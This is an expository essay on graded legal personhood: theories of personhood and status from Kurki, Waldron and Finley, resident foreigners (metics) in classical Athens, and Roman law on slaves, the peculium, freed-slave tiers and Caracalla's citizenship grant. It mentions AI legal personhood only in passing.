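# Legal systems that gave some people lesser standing, how they lasted and how they ended

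## What it means for the law to grade persons

For most of recorded history, people who lived under the same laws did not hold the same basic rights. Citizens of ancient Athens lived beside free foreigners who paid a special tax and could not vote. Roman owners bought and sold slaves, and could free them into citizenship. Colonial assemblies in English America made slavery hereditary and tied it to race, and the framers of the United States Constitution later counted three fifths of the enslaved population when they allotted seats in Congress. English judges treated a wife's legal identity as largely absorbed into her husband's. France and the United States ruled colonial populations who owed them allegiance but lacked the rights of their citizens, and rulers in Nepal and India gave legal force to caste. Lawmakers counted members of all these groups as persons for some purposes but not for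 others. Courts tried and punished them, and often let them trade, hold goods or bring some kinds of lawsuit.

A *legal person* is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. The category includes limited companies, and many human beings have lived under laws that excluded them from it. Legal personhood also differs from *moral status*, the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake. The law can let a company own property without assuming that it has moral status, and an enslaved woman had moral status whatever a court held about her.

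### Standing comes in pieces

Suppose a town lets foreigners live and work there under a residence permit, and Marta, a baker, holds one. When a café owner refuses to pay for a month's bread, she sues him in her own name and the court orders him to pay. But permit holders cannot own land. A citizen owns the land under her bakery, and if he sells it, she has to move. Her power to sue does not give her the power to own land. The town council could let her own land, or take away her power to sue, at any time.

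Each of these rights, powers, duties and protections is a *legal incident*. Marta has a *lesser status*, a legal position that gives a class of people some of the incidents of full standing but not others.

The legal philosopher Visa Kurki gives a fuller list in *Legal Personhood* (2023). He starts with the passive incidents of legal personhood, which even a newborn has in a modern Western legal system. These are protection of life, liberty and body, the capacity to own property, and freedom from being anyone's property. He also includes the means of redress. A guardian can sue in the child's name, a court can award the child damages, and a prosecutor can treat the child as the victim of a crime. Adults normally have active incidents as well. They make their own contracts without a representative, and they answer for their own crimes and for the harm they do to others.

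A legal system can impose the burdens of personhood, such as criminal responsibility, without granting most of the benefits. Kurki notes that in the American South before the Civil War, slaves were not persons for most legal purposes, yet courts prosecuted them as responsible agents.

### Whether personhood comes whole

Legal theorists disagree about what to call someone with lesser legal standing. On one theory, a being is either a person in law or not, with nothing in between. The law first recognizes a being as able to hold rights, and particular rights follow through contracts, inheritance or statute. Lawyers in continental Europe call this ability legal capacity, and Kurki counts the theory as one version of what he calls the Orthodox View. On this theory, a wife who could not make a contract was still a person, though one with few rights, while a slave was not a person, and any protection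 the law gave a slave cannot be called a right.

Under a looser version of the Orthodox View, a single right or duty is enough to make someone a legal person. *AI as Legal Persons*, a chapter by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor on whether AI systems could have legal standing, calls this the singularist view. Like the stricter version, it doesn't recognize partial persons, but it counts almost everyone as a person. A slave with one enforceable protection is fully a person, and so, on some readings, is a dog protected by a cruelty statute.

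The rival theory treats personhood as a cluster of incidents. Kurki, who calls his version the Bundle Theory, compares it to ownership. An owner can usually use a thing, sell it, lend it and keep others off it, but may lack one of these powers and still be the owner. In the same way, a legal person holds a large number of the incidents in the inventory, but no single one is required. On this theory, "partial personhood" is a literal description. A human being can also be a person in some respects and a thing in others, or be neither a person nor a thing. An outlaw in medieval England or Sweden, for example, lost his rights, but nobody could legally own him.

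Kurki's main argument for the cluster draws on the theory of rights. On the interest theory, someone holds a right when another person's duty serves their interests. On the will theory, someone holds a right when they can choose to enforce or waive another person's duty. American slaves held rights on either account, since some laws protected them from some kinds of harm and they could appeal against criminal convictions. If whoever holds a right is a person, then slaves were legal persons, which hardly any lawyer or historian accepts. Kurki therefore rejects the claim that holding a right makes someone a person.

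The capacity version avoids that contradiction, because a defender can say that the duty not to maim a slave was owed to the owner. This fits claims for damages well enough, since the owner sued and kept the money, but it fits poorly with any law that punished an owner for killing his own slave. Kurki's second objection is specific to the capacity version. A woman who could make contracts and own property, but whom anyone could hit or kill without legal consequence, would have the capacity for rights that the theory requires, yet it would still be odd to call her a legal person.

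The cluster theory draws no clear line between persons and non-persons, and it has to explain how holding rights differs from being a person. Fasel, in *Shaving Ockham*, a review of Kurki's earlier book on the subject, thinks a simpler rule would serve as well, namely that a legal person is a holder of *fundamental* rights. By these he means strong protections of basic interests, which other people's interests cannot easily override and which the holder or a representative can enforce in court. Under this rule, slaves were not persons because they lacked such rights. The rule gives a less clear answer for a married woman or a resident foreigner who had some fundamental protections and lacked others. Deciding how many are enough brings back the degrees that the rule was meant to remove.

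Applying the all-or-nothing theory to antiquity would be a mistake. Lawyers often credit the Roman jurist Gaius's textbook with dividing the world into persons and things, but it discusses slaves under both headings. Kurki traces the strict division to Renaissance scholars and to nineteenth-century German jurisprudence, which the English legal philosopher John Austin brought into English. The cluster theory describes the historical cases better because it focuses on what a given group could and could not do.

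Even so, the label "person" has mattered wherever a statute depended on it. *Who are Law's Persons?*, an article by the legal theorist Ngaire Naffine, gives an example: the law reserved some government posts for "persons", and that word still kept women out of them decades after 1900.

### Conditions and kinds

A six-year-old cannot sign a lease or conduct a lawsuit alone, but nobody considers childhood a caste. Lacking a legal right or power therefore does not by itself show that the law ranks people. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes two kinds of legal status in his 2009 lecture *Law, Dignity and Self-Control*.

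A *condition-status* applies to a situation that anyone might end up in, through a stage of life, a choice or bad luck. Waldron's examples include infancy, marriage, military service, a felony conviction, insanity, bankruptcy and being an alien. A bankrupt loses certain powers over money, but this implies nothing about what sort of human being he is. A *sortal-status* rests on the idea that there are different kinds of person. It fixes someone's place in the law permanently, whatever the person does. Waldron lists villeinage (the serfdom of medieval England), slavery, the racial categories of apartheid South Africa and of American law until at least 1867, and the separate status that some legal systems have given to women.

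Caste and American slavery fit the second description closely, since both were inherited and their defenders appealed to inborn difference. Other cases resemble conditions but also depended on sex or descent. Waldron lists marriage and alienage as conditions, and a wife under coverture entered her status by consent and left it when her husband died. But marriage took legal powers from only one spouse, and sex decided which one. A foreigner's position in Athens resembled ordinary alienage, except that it passed to children born in the city. Colonial governments often described their subjects as pupils not yet ready for citizenship, as if they were children, but separated pupils from citizens largely by descent.

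Roman slavery is the hardest case to classify. Capture could enslave a free person, and an owner could free a slave through *manumission*, so by Waldron's definition Roman slavery was not purely sortal, although he counts slavery among his examples. It seems best to treat the two kinds of status as ends of a range, and to ask in each case how much of the status came from what had happened to people and how much from what others said they were.

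Waldron also takes up an old dispute over whether status means anything beyond the list of incidents. Austin thought it did not, and that terms like "infant" and "alien" were only a convenient shorthand for textbook writers. His teacher, Jeremy Bentham, held that a status had a basis around which the rights and duties were arranged. Waldron sides with Bentham because the incidents of a status are connected by an underlying reason. A child's inability to make contracts, for example, makes sense beside the parents' duty to provide for the child. The same reason can also produce new incidents, so the list is never complete. Waldron has benign examples in mind, but the point also applies to harsh ones. Once lawmakers accept that some class of people is dangerous or incapable, they can keep using that belief to justify new restrictions.

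The law has raised some people's standing as well as lowering others'. In 1606 officers stopped the Countess of Rutland's coach in London and held her for seven or eight days until she paid a debt of £1,000. The court of Star Chamber ruled the arrest unlawful and punished the creditor. The judges reasoned that a countess was a peer of the realm, and that the law presumed she had enough land for a creditor to pursue instead of arresting her. Commoners had no such protection. Waldron observes that all debtors now have it, and he takes this as typical of how ranks disappeared. In his view, modern law gives everyone a single status modelled on the high ranks of the past, though he concedes that relics of the old gradations remain. As a history of how the lesser statuses ended, his claim needs testing case by case, because a government can abolish a legal rank and leave most of the disadvantage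 in place.

### One line or several

Moses Finley, a historian of Greece and Rome, similarly treated rights as separable. In the early 1960s he described all human beings as "bundles of claims, privileges, immunities, liabilities and obligations". He held that a man's status was the total of those he had or could acquire, which placed him on a spectrum. He thought that early Greece had many positions on this spectrum, that classical Athens and Rome reduced them to a simple division between slave and free, and that the variety returned under the Roman Empire. Finley acknowledged that the idea of a continuum did not fit classical Athens. Müller (2014), in *(De)constructing Politeia*, examines how well it fits the Greek cities of the following centuries.

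Müller finds evidence there for the separable bundle. Cities voted single privileges to favoured foreigners, such as the right to acquire a house or land, without making them citizens. Yet the broad classes of citizen, foreigner and slave lasted until at least the first century BCE. In 133 BCE the city of Pergamon, in what is now western Turkey, raised the status of whole groups by decree. Free residents without political rights became citizens, and listed people of servile status took the free residents' former status. Each group moved up one *tier*, or rank in a legal order with several ranks of standing. Under such a law, people move from one tier to the next on a given day.

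A more serious problem with a spectrum is that it has only one dimension. The Marxist historian G. E. M. de Ste. Croix called the spectrum an unfortunate metaphor, and pointed out that Finley himself described Roman elites as moving in crisscrossing categories. Wealth, birth, occupation, friends and legal rights can each give the same person a different rank. A freed slave in Rome might be far richer than a freeborn neighbour and still be barred from public offices. Sociologists since the 1940s have treated such mismatches as a normal feature of social rank.

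The problem remains even if one compares only legal rights. Suppose that in Marta's town a citizen's wife may own land but may sue only through her husband, while Marta may sue but may not own land. Each woman has a right the other lacks, so a list of their rights doesn't show which of them stands lower. A reader could rank them only by deciding how much each right is worth, and a baker whose customers haven't paid might decide differently from a landowner's daughter. Some legal orders did impose a single ranking from above. The Indian jurist B. R. Ambedkar called caste a system of graded inequality because every group but the lowest had someone beneath it. But one needs evidence to conclude that the tiers in a given place formed a single ranking.

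### The questions put to each case

The same six questions apply to every case, from Athens to caste.

1. Whom did the law place in the lesser status, and by what test? Birth, sex, descent, capture and place of residence have all served, and an official could apply some of them far more easily than others.
2. Which incidents did these people hold, and which did the law withhold?
3. Who gained? The answer may be an owner, a husband, a treasury, or a poorer group of full citizens who kept someone below them.
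4. What reasons did defenders give, and did those reasons concern a condition or a kind of person?
5. What exit routes existed? An *exit route* is a lawful way for a person to move from a lesser status to a higher one. It matters who controlled it, what it cost, and whether the person who took it arrived at full standing or at another tier short of it.
6. How did the status end? An exit route moves one person and leaves the status in place for everyone else. Ending the status takes a change in the law itself, and the withheld incidents may then arrive together, one at a time over decades, or never in full.

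## Resident foreigners in classical Athens

In the fourth century BC, a foreigner could visit Athens for about a month. Anyone who stayed longer had to become a *metic*, a free resident without citizenship, even if they planned to leave. The rule covered traders from Sidon, in what is now Lebanon, who meant to stay only until they finished their business, until the Athenians voted to exempt those who lived in Sidon and exercised their civic rights there. Freed slaves who remained in the city also became metics. A census in the 310s BC counted 10,000 metics and 21,000 citizens.

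### The sponsor and the tax

A newcomer had to name an Athenian citizen as sponsor (*prostates*) and start paying a yearly tax, the *metoikion*, of 12 drachmas for a man and 6 for a woman. Twelve drachmas was roughly two weeks' pay for a skilled workman in the late fifth century. The historian Joshua Sosin, in *A Metic was a Metic*, stresses that overstaying made a person liable for the tax but did not automatically make them a metic (resident foreigner); payment completed the change. Athenians therefore treated the tax as a test of status. When a man called Euxitheos went to court in the 340s because his local district had struck him off its roll of citizens, he demanded to know where he had ever paid the metic tax.

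According to Niku's *Aspects of the Taxation of Foreign Residents in Hellenistic Athens* (2002), the poll tax on resident foreigners, or metics, brought the city a fair income but would have burdened only the poorest of them. The tax was harsh in other ways. Citizens paid taxes on property but never on their own persons, and the city could sell a metic who defaulted into slavery, which it could not do to a citizen. According to a speech attributed to Demosthenes, the politician Aristogeiton hit a metic woman who had once rescued him after she reproached him for ingratitude. When she kept complaining to her acquaintances, he dragged her to the office that sold defaulters. She escaped sale only because she had paid the tax.

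Historians know less about what the sponsor did. *The Citizenship Debates, Lysias, and the Metics in Athens after the Restoration* (Vagios 2018) sets out the rival views: the sponsor may have been a permanent legal representative, a general guarantor, or just a name that the metic gave at registration. Vagios favours the view that the role was mainly symbolic, because living "under" a citizen put a free adult close to the position of a slave living under a master. Even so, a foreigner without a sponsor risked prosecution. Vagios, relying on the *Suda*, a Byzantine encyclopedia, gives the penalty as confiscation of property, while Sosin thinks that a convicted foreigner was sold as a slave.

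### What metics owed and what they lacked

Metics could not vote in the Assembly, sit on juries or hold office, and by some point in the fourth century they could not lawfully marry citizens. They also could not own land or houses, so a metic baker, like Marta in the earlier example, worked on land someone else owned.

Metics had to serve in the fleet or in their own infantry units, which commanders kept for defence at home. When the Assembly voted a war tax, the better-off metics paid a sixth of the total through their own payment groups.

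Metics (resident foreigners) could use the courts, but on worse terms than citizens. A separate magistrate, the polemarch, handled their cases, and a prosecutor could demand that a metic find sureties, a serious handicap for the poor. Someone who deliberately killed a citizen could be sentenced to death, but the killer of a metic faced exile at most. Outside politics and land ownership, metics could live full lives in the city. Foreign communities ran their own cults and associations, and rich metics could sponsor choruses at some dramatic festivals.

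Metics could not become citizens by right, however long they lived in Athens and even if they were born there, and they could not apply for citizenship. The citizens in the Assembly could vote to grant it to a foreigner for exceptional services, but most of those they honoured were foreign rulers who had no intention of moving to Athens.

### The law of 451/0 BC

Pericles, the leading politician of the day, carried the law that barred the children of metics (resident foreigners) from citizenship. From 451/0 BC (the Athenian year ran from summer to summer), the city was to accept as citizens only people whose parents were both Athenian.

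Scholars disagree about when metic status began. Many trace it to 508/7 BC, when Kleisthenes reorganised the citizen body into local districts called demes. Geoffrey Bakewell favours the 460s, because in Aeschylus' play *Suppliants*, performed in 463, the city of Argos receives refugee women on terms much like those of Athenian metics, including having a sponsor. Watson (2010), in *The Origin of Metic Status at Athens*, argues that the Athenians created the status together with Pericles' citizenship law of 451/0.

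Watson argues that so many immigrants became citizens between 480 and 450 BC that Athenian law could hardly have been placing immigrants in a separate status already. Athens seems to have had 25,000 to 30,000 male citizens in 480, judging by the forces it sent against the Persian invasion. For 450, Watson takes a figure of 40,000 to 50,000, based on the campaigns Athens fought on at least three fronts at once between 459 and 454. Greek populations rarely grew by as much as half a per cent a year over the long run, and at that rate there would have been only about 29,000 to 35,000 citizens by 450. Watson concludes that some 11,000 to 15,000 outsiders, most of them immigrants, joined the citizen body in between.

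The argument depends on the estimated number of citizens in 480. Athens supplied 180 warships that year, and each needed a crew of 200, or 36,000 men in all. The low estimate assumes that many of the rowers were not citizens or that the ships sailed short-handed. If 36,000 citizens had rowed, ordinary growth would have produced nearly 42,000 by 450, leaving no need to assume immigration. An inscription from about 460 is also a problem for Watson, because in it the deme of Skambonidai distinguished between its own members and *metoikoi*. Watson replies that the word still meant simply "immigrants", some of whom were citizens. But an immigrant became a citizen by joining a deme, so one who had joined Skambonidai should have counted among its members.

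Many of the men who voted for the law in 451/0 may have been recent arrivals or the sons of immigrants, so their motive needs explaining. According to an ancient account of the Athenian constitution, they acted because there were too many citizens. Watson accepts this but adds pride as a motive. Athens was rich and led an alliance of Greek states, and Athenians had begun to describe themselves as *autochthonous*, a people who had always lived on the same soil. A family that had arrived a generation earlier could claim that ancestry as eagerly as any other. The same voters left immigration open because they wanted foreigners' work and money.

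The myth also changed the kind of reason given for foreigners' lesser standing. Being a foreigner is normally a condition, in Waldron's sense, that a person can leave behind, but no immigrant could acquire descent from the soil of Attica, the countryside around Athens.

### Ranks among the metics

The Assembly could grant foreigners some of the rights they lacked, one at a time. One grant let a foreigner buy land or a house. Another allowed a metic to serve in the army and pay the war tax "with the Athenians", in the citizens' units and payment groups. A third, *isoteleia* or equal taxation, removed the metic tax and probably the fees that foreigners paid to trade in the marketplace. Some metics valued equal taxation so highly that they had the title carved on their tombstones in place of the name of their home city. The Assembly also made grants to whole communities, such as the merchants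 from Kition in Cyprus, who won permission to buy land for a temple of Aphrodite.

How finely such grants divided Athenian society is a matter of argument. In *Status in Classical Athens* (2013), Deborah Kamen builds on Finley's idea of a spectrum and identifies ten groups. From the bottom, they are:

1. ordinary slaves
2. privileged slaves
3. freed slaves whose freedom was conditional
4. ordinary metics, including other freed slaves
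5. privileged metics
6. bastards
7. citizens who had lost their rights
8. naturalised citizens
9. female citizens
10. male citizens

She argues that the familiar division into citizens, metics and slaves reflects how Athenians liked to picture their society and hides much of how status worked in practice.

A reviewer of Kamen's book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* found the general point convincing but doubted two of the groups. A slave's privileges lasted only as long as the owner's goodwill, so they hardly made a separate status. The evidence for conditional freedom at Athens is thin, and part of it rests on an analogy with later documents from Delphi. The reviewer also thought that people clustered around the three traditional groups, since most of the groups in between were small. This seems right for a legal comparison, because the law distinguished metics from citizens in several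 ways, while a privileged metic differed from an ordinary one in whatever privileges the Assembly had granted.

Kamen treats freeborn and freed metics as legally distinct types, but Sosin objects that the law had only one. Both groups became liable to the same tax, needed a sponsor, went before the same magistrate and faced enslavement for failing to comply. A former owner could sue a freed slave who "departed" from him or registered a different sponsor, and a freed slave who lost went back into slavery. But Sosin thinks this was a privilege of citizen slaveholders. A slave freed by another metic could not have named the former owner as sponsor, since sponsors had to be citizens. The property of a freed slave who died childless also went to the former owner, because the law recognised no parents or siblings of a slave who might inherit. Sosin concludes that both rules belonged to the law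 of slavery and inheritance, and had nothing to do with metics as such.

He gives his own son, a naturalised American, as an example. Special laws governed how the boy became a citizen, but he and his father are both simply citizens.

Sosin is persuasive about how Athenians classified people, but it made little difference to a freed slave which branch of the law put him at risk. A freed metic, unlike a freeborn one, often had a former owner who could sue him. Sosin accepts that freed slaves led more precarious lives and that this may even have been a legal fact. The freed metic stood slightly lower if one counts legal incidents, such as rights and liabilities, as the cluster theory of personhood does, although an Athenian official would have recorded the same status for both.

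### Two blocked grants

The Athenians did once offer citizenship to large numbers of metics and slaves. In 406 BC, when they were short of men for the war against Sparta, they offered it to those who would row in the fleet that fought at Arginousai.

A similar offer failed three years later. Sparta had won the war and installed a group of oligarchs, the Thirty, whose opponents included metics and slaves as well as citizens. One of the metics was the speechwriter Lysias, who was born in Athens to a father from Syracuse. He gave the democrats 2,000 drachmas and 200 shields and helped pay for 300 mercenaries. After the democrats returned in 403, their leader Thrasyboulos proposed citizenship for everyone who had taken part in the struggle. The Assembly approved, which made Lysias a citizen, but only briefly.

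Then Archinos, another of the returning democrats, challenged the decree in court on procedural grounds and had it annulled. He proposed instead to give olive crowns and money for sacrifices to the seventy or so men who had begun the revolt, all of them native Athenians. Plutarch reports that Lysias wrote a speech, now lost, in defence of the decree. Voters also rejected a proposal by Phormisios to restrict citizenship to landowners, which would have excluded almost 5,000 Athenians. Vagios reads both the decree and Phormisios' proposal as partisan moves that threatened the fragile peace between democrats and oligarchs. The Assembly went back to Pericles' rule that citizens must have two Athenian parents, but applied it only to those born after 403. Citizens with one foreign parent therefore kept their citizenship, while the metics who had fought for the democracy remained metics.

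The next attempt to make metics citizens came in 338 BC, after Philip II of Macedon defeated Athens and its allies at Chaeronea. An invasion seemed imminent, and the orator Hypereides carried a proposal to free slaves, grant metics citizenship and restore the rights of disfranchised Athenians so that all of them could defend the city. Philip offered peace, and the grant never took effect. Aristogeiton prosecuted Hypereides for proposing an illegal decree. According to later accounts, Hypereides said in his defence that the battle of Chaeronea, not he, had made the proposal. The jury acquitted him.

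In both cases, the metics offered citizenship had fought or were about to fight for the city, the service Athenians most respected in a citizen. The offer did not continue after the danger had passed.

### Access without the vote

The position of metics did improve in other ways in the fourth century. The political scientist Federica Carugati argues in *Tradeoffs of Inclusion* that Athenians in this period widened access to economic and legal institutions without sharing political power.

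The law against *hubris*, or deliberate humiliation, protected everyone who lived in Athenian territory, even slaves. According to *Athens on the Doorstep*, a paper on the city's development, this protection cost money to enforce and made citizens' own privileges less exclusive. The paper argues that citizens agreed to it because the city gained from trade, specialised labour and tax revenue, all of which depended on foreigners wanting to live there. *Is development uniquely modern?* makes this part of a larger argument that Athens outgrew an economy in which a ruling group lives off privileges reserved for itself, and did so without liberal democratic institutions or a strong central state.

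Athenian writers recognized that resident foreigners, or metics, brought the city money. Isocrates promised his audience that peace would double the city's revenues and fill it with merchants and metics. Xenophon, in *Ways and Means*, proposed measures to revive the economy by attracting more metics. Neither writer proposed giving them the vote in these passages. This arrangement suited citizens well, because they gained taxes and goods from new merchants without sharing power with them.

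Metics' gains had limits even outside politics. Vagios notes that a metic could not personally bring the public prosecution for hubris and had to find a citizen willing to do it. The woman whom Aristogeiton hit was in that position. Metics still could not own land without a special vote, and those who defaulted on the metic tax were still sold into slavery. They had gained a considerable amount, but they had no say in the terms, which citizens could have changed at any meeting of the Assembly.

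### How the status faded

No decree abolishing metic status survives, and perhaps none existed. Niku (2004), in *When and Why Did the Athenian metoikia System Disappear?*, concludes from inscriptions that the status had lapsed by 229/8 BC.

The last known mention of the metic tax dates from about 321/0, but Athens went on granting equal taxation into the 280s and possibly the 250s, which would have been pointless if the tax had gone. In 262/1 Athens lost a war against Antigonus Gonatas, king of Macedon, who stationed troops in the city and took its army into his service. Separate units for citizens and metics no longer made much sense, and Niku finds no sign of the war tax in these years. By the time Macedonian control ended in 229/8, she argues, the old distinctions had been out of use for a generation, and the city had more urgent business than reviving them. Soon afterwards a foreigner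 named Apollas was among those who advanced the war tax on behalf of others, a role that had once belonged to the 300 richest citizens.

David Whitehead, who wrote the standard modern study of metics, suggested instead that Antigonus might have abolished the status in 262/1 to humiliate the Athenians. Niku doubts this, because metics had no political power. Abolishing their status would not have weakened the citizens' control of the city, and the king had already taken much of that control away.

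The evidence on marriage and descent is better. A fourth-century law banned mixed marriages, which Pericles' law had not done. A foreign man who lived as husband with an Athenian woman could be sold along with his property, and the successful prosecutor received a third of the proceeds. A citizen man who lived as husband with a foreign woman was fined 1,000 drachmas. From the 380s, decrees that made a foreigner a citizen usually made his descendants citizens too. His wife generally remained a foreigner, so their children would otherwise have failed the requirement of two citizen parents. The clause disappears from about 229, and Niku infers that the children of a citizen father and a foreign mother now qualified automatically.

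Gravestones suggest that Athenian men came to marry foreign women and that the sons of these marriages could be citizens. One scholar counts five foreign wives of Athenian men from the third century BC and the turn of the second, and twenty from the second century. One of them, Methyllion from Myrrhine, married Hegemachos of the deme Leukonoe. A later inscription lists an Andreas, son of Hegemachos, as a member of the same deme, so he may have been their son and was a citizen. The families are identified by matching names, so any single case could be a coincidence. All the stones commemorate foreign women, so it is less certain that a foreign man could marry an Athenian woman on the same terms.

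The disappearance of the tax is harder to establish. Niku restated her case in *The Official Status of the Foreign Residents in Athens, 322-120 B.C.* (2007). A reviewer objected that the book inferred the end of the tax from a lack of late grants of equal taxation, and then inferred the end of the status from the end of the tax. Fewer inscriptions of any kind survive from those years, and the city also gave equal taxation to foreigners who had business in Athens but did not live there. The tax may have continued for some time after its last surviving mention.

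Even on Niku's account, in which the status ended, foreigners in Athens after 229/8 still could not vote and still needed a special grant to own land.

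## Slaves, freed slaves and citizens in Roman law

A slave freed in Rome could become a citizen the same day, and the children she bore afterwards were free from birth, whereas a slave freed in Athens became a metic (a resident non-citizen), as did any children. Before she was freed, a Roman slave had almost no standing in private law, which governs property, contracts and the family. Her owner could sell her, and could also kill her until the emperor Antoninus Pius (138–161) made owners liable for killing a slave without cause. Anything she acquired belonged to her owner, according to Gaius, whose textbook appears in English as the Latin Library's *First Commentary*.

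Roman slaves ran shops and farms, and some captained ships. This caused difficulty for people who did business with them because, according to the jurist Ulpian, a slave could neither owe nor be owed anything. He wrote that people who spoke of a slave's debts were describing a fact, not an obligation in civil law. The praetor, the magistrate in charge of the civil courts, therefore let creditors sue the owner. The emperor Justinian's lawyers later gathered the rules in book 15 of the *Digest*, an anthology of older legal writing that he issued in AD 533. Scott (1932) translated it in *The Digest or Pandects*.

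### The peculium

An owner could let a slave keep and manage a fund, the *peculium*, which legally remained the owner's property. It might contain cash, land, money owed by others and other slaves, who could have funds of their own. Savings and gifts could add to it. The owner did not have to know every item in the fund, but anything the slave stole from him did not count as part of it. He could take the whole fund back.

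Suppose a slave called Stichus, a stock name in the jurists' examples, runs a clothes shop. His peculium is worth 1,000 sesterces, and he owes his owner 200. He buys cloth on credit for 1,500 and cannot pay, so the merchant sues the owner. The court then works out how much the owner must pay.

1. It values the peculium as it stands at judgment, even if the fund was empty when the merchant sued. Here it is worth 1,000.
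2. It adds back anything the owner took out in bad faith, for instance by moving stock to someone else because he expected a lawsuit. Here he took nothing.
3. It deducts the 200 that Stichus owes the owner, which leaves 800.
4. It orders the owner to pay the claim up to that amount. The merchant, who is owed 1,500, recovers at most 800.

The merchant can sue again for the other 700 if the fund grows, but he cannot make the owner give security for it in advance. If Stichus has several creditors, the first to win a judgment has priority.

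Ulpian defended deducting the slave's debt to the owner from the slave's fund by presuming that the owner, as the most diligent creditor, had already collected it. He also let the owner deduct what the slave owed to other people under the owner's control. The presumption was generous to owners, who could inspect the slave's accounts and empty the fund at will, while outside creditors could do neither.

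The merchant could recover more if the owner had gained from the purchase. If Stichus used 300 sesterces' worth of the cloth to dress the owner's other slaves, then on Ulpian's reasoning the first 200 would cancel the debt to the owner, and the remaining 100 would count as a benefit to the owner. The court would have nothing to deduct, so the merchant could recover 1,100.

Alfenus, a jurist of the first century BC, applied the same idea to a slave who rented a farm from his owner. The owner told him to sell some unsuitable oxen and buy others with the money. The slave bought new oxen but never paid for them, and then ran out of funds. Alfenus held that the owner, who now had the new oxen, owed the seller only the amount by which their value exceeded the price of the old ones.

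An owner who authorised a slave's deal was liable for all of it. He could give general permission by telling people to do whatever business they liked with his slave Stichus at the owner's risk. If he put up a notice in the shop forbidding business with the slave, he was no longer liable for deals the slave made as shop manager, but a creditor could still claim against the peculium, the property the owner let the slave manage. If the owner sold or freed the slave, or the slave died, creditors had one year to make that claim.

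The peculium resembles the limited liability of a modern company, and some writers have proposed a version of it for AI systems. Roman owners could profit from a slave's business while usually risking only what they had put into it. The slave had no matching protection, and an owner who stole from the peculium did not even have to credit the stolen amount back to it.

Roman jurists recognised a slave's debt as a "natural" obligation, so another person could stand surety for it, and a creditor whom the slave had paid could keep the money. The jurists were explaining what a court ought to do, so their opinions are poor evidence of how often merchants sued or how much they collected.

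### Citizens, Latins and the lowest class

Some slaves paid for their freedom, occasionally with borrowed money. If an owner freed a slave and did not take back the peculium, the property the slave had been allowed to manage, the law treated it as a gift. The freed slave still could not sue his old customers unless the owner transferred the claims to him. His new status depended on his age, the owner's legal title to him and how he was freed.

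Gaius divided freed slaves into three tiers. To become a citizen, a slave had to be over thirty, belong to someone with full Roman title, and be formally freed through a ceremony before a magistrate, entry on the census, or a will. The age rule came from a law of AD 4, the *lex Aelia Sentia*. A younger slave could still become a citizen if the owner showed a good reason to a council, which at Rome had five senators and five knights (members of the wealthy order below the senate). Good reasons included freeing the owner's own child, a teacher, or a woman the owner intended to marry.

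Freed citizens remained legally tied to their former owner, who became their patron. *The Patron-Freedwoman Relationship in Roman Law* explains that Romans thought an owner deserved compensation for the property and labour he gave up. Freed citizens owed their patron respect and often days of work they had sworn to perform, and he could claim part of their estate if they died childless. These duties did not pass to children born after their mother was freed. Children born earlier stayed slaves unless the owner freed them too, and Lavan (2016), in *The Spread of Roman Citizenship, 14-212 CE*, points out that this gave owners a reason to free women later than men.

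A slave freed without meeting all three conditions became a *Junian Latin*, free but not a citizen. *Junian Latinity in the Roman Empire* (López Barja, Masi Doria and Roth, 2023) traces the name to the *lex Iunia*, a law of uncertain date. Gaius says that before this law, people freed this way still counted as slaves, so the new status improved their position.

Junian Latins could own property and trade. They could not make a will or inherit directly under anyone else's, although they could benefit from a trust. When they died, their property went to the patron as if it had been a peculium. Salvian, a fifth-century Christian writer, wrote that such people lived as freeborn and died as slaves. If Stichus's owner had freed him at twenty-eight, in front of friends, he might have spent thirty years building a business and still have been unable to leave any of it to his children.

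The lowest tier of freed slaves, the *dediticii*, took its name from enemies who had surrendered unconditionally. It consisted of former slaves whom an owner had chained, branded or made to fight as gladiators, and those convicted of an offence after torture. They could never become citizens. If they settled within a hundred miles of Rome, the authorities sold them back into slavery.

Another law, the *lex Fufia Caninia*, limited how many slaves an owner could free by will. Someone with between three and ten could free half of them. The proportion was smaller for owners with more slaves, and nobody could free more than a hundred. Some owners wrote the names in a circle to hide which came first, so that nobody could tell which slaves were over the limit. In that case, none of them became free. The law did not limit how many slaves owners could free while they were alive. Roman lawmakers did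 not use a racial test here, as lawmakers in English America later did.

### How a Junian Latin became a citizen

Gaius lists several exit routes, which successive lawmakers had added over about a century:

- **A child.** A Latin who married a citizen or another Latin before seven adult citizen witnesses, and had a child who reached the age of one, could apply to a magistrate. Both parents became citizens if they were both Latins. Lawmakers first offered this only to people freed before the age of thirty, then to all Latins.
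- **Service.** Six years in the guards at Rome earned citizenship, and the senate later reduced the term to three.
- **A ship.** Claudius rewarded Latins who built a ship that could hold 10,000 measures of grain and used it to supply Rome for six years.
- **A house.** Nero accepted a Latin worth at least 200,000 sesterces who spent half of it on building a house in Rome.
- **Milling.** Trajan offered citizenship to Latins who ground a hundred measures of grain a day in Rome for three years.
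- **A second manumission.** An owner with full title could free a Latin again, this time formally.

The routes to citizenship through a ship, a house or a mill served the city's needs for food and buildings, but only the rich could use the first two. Far more people could qualify by having a child. The number of Latins who became citizens is unknown. Lavan allows for 10 to 90 per cent of slaves freed before the age of thirty dying as Latins, and 5 to 20 per cent of those freed later. López Barja de Quiroga (2018) quotes a warning that inscriptions are of limited help, since Junian Latins did not have distinctive names.

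### Caracalla's grant

In 212 or early 213 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to all, or nearly all, the free inhabitants of the empire. Contemporaries wrote little about it. A damaged papyrus probably preserves the edict, and Ulpian and the historian Cassius Dio mention it briefly. Many modern historians inferred from this that the grant changed little. A. N. Sherwin-White, who wrote the standard history of Roman citizenship, treated it as the last step in a vast process that had already made citizenship common and less valuable.

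Lavan tested this by estimating what share of free people in the provinces were already citizens. He left out Italy, where free people had long been citizens, and modelled the ways people in the provinces became citizens: army service, holding office in certain towns, grants to whole communities, grants to individuals, and manumission. The model has about forty uncertain quantities, such as the number of slaves and the death rate among soldiers, and he set a lowest and a highest plausible value for each. Citizens made up 7 per cent of the free provincial population in 212 when he set every quantity to the extreme that produced the fewest citizens, and 85 per cent when he used the opposite extremes.

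That range is too wide to settle much, but its ends are very unlikely because they require all the quantities to be at an extreme at once. Lavan therefore had a computer pick random values within the ranges and calculate the result 50,000 times. In 95 per cent of the runs, between 15 and 33 per cent of free provincials were citizens just before Caracalla's edict, with a median of 23 per cent. For AD 14 he puts the figure at 4 to 7 per cent. On these estimates, the edict would have changed the status of at least two thirds of the free people in the provinces.

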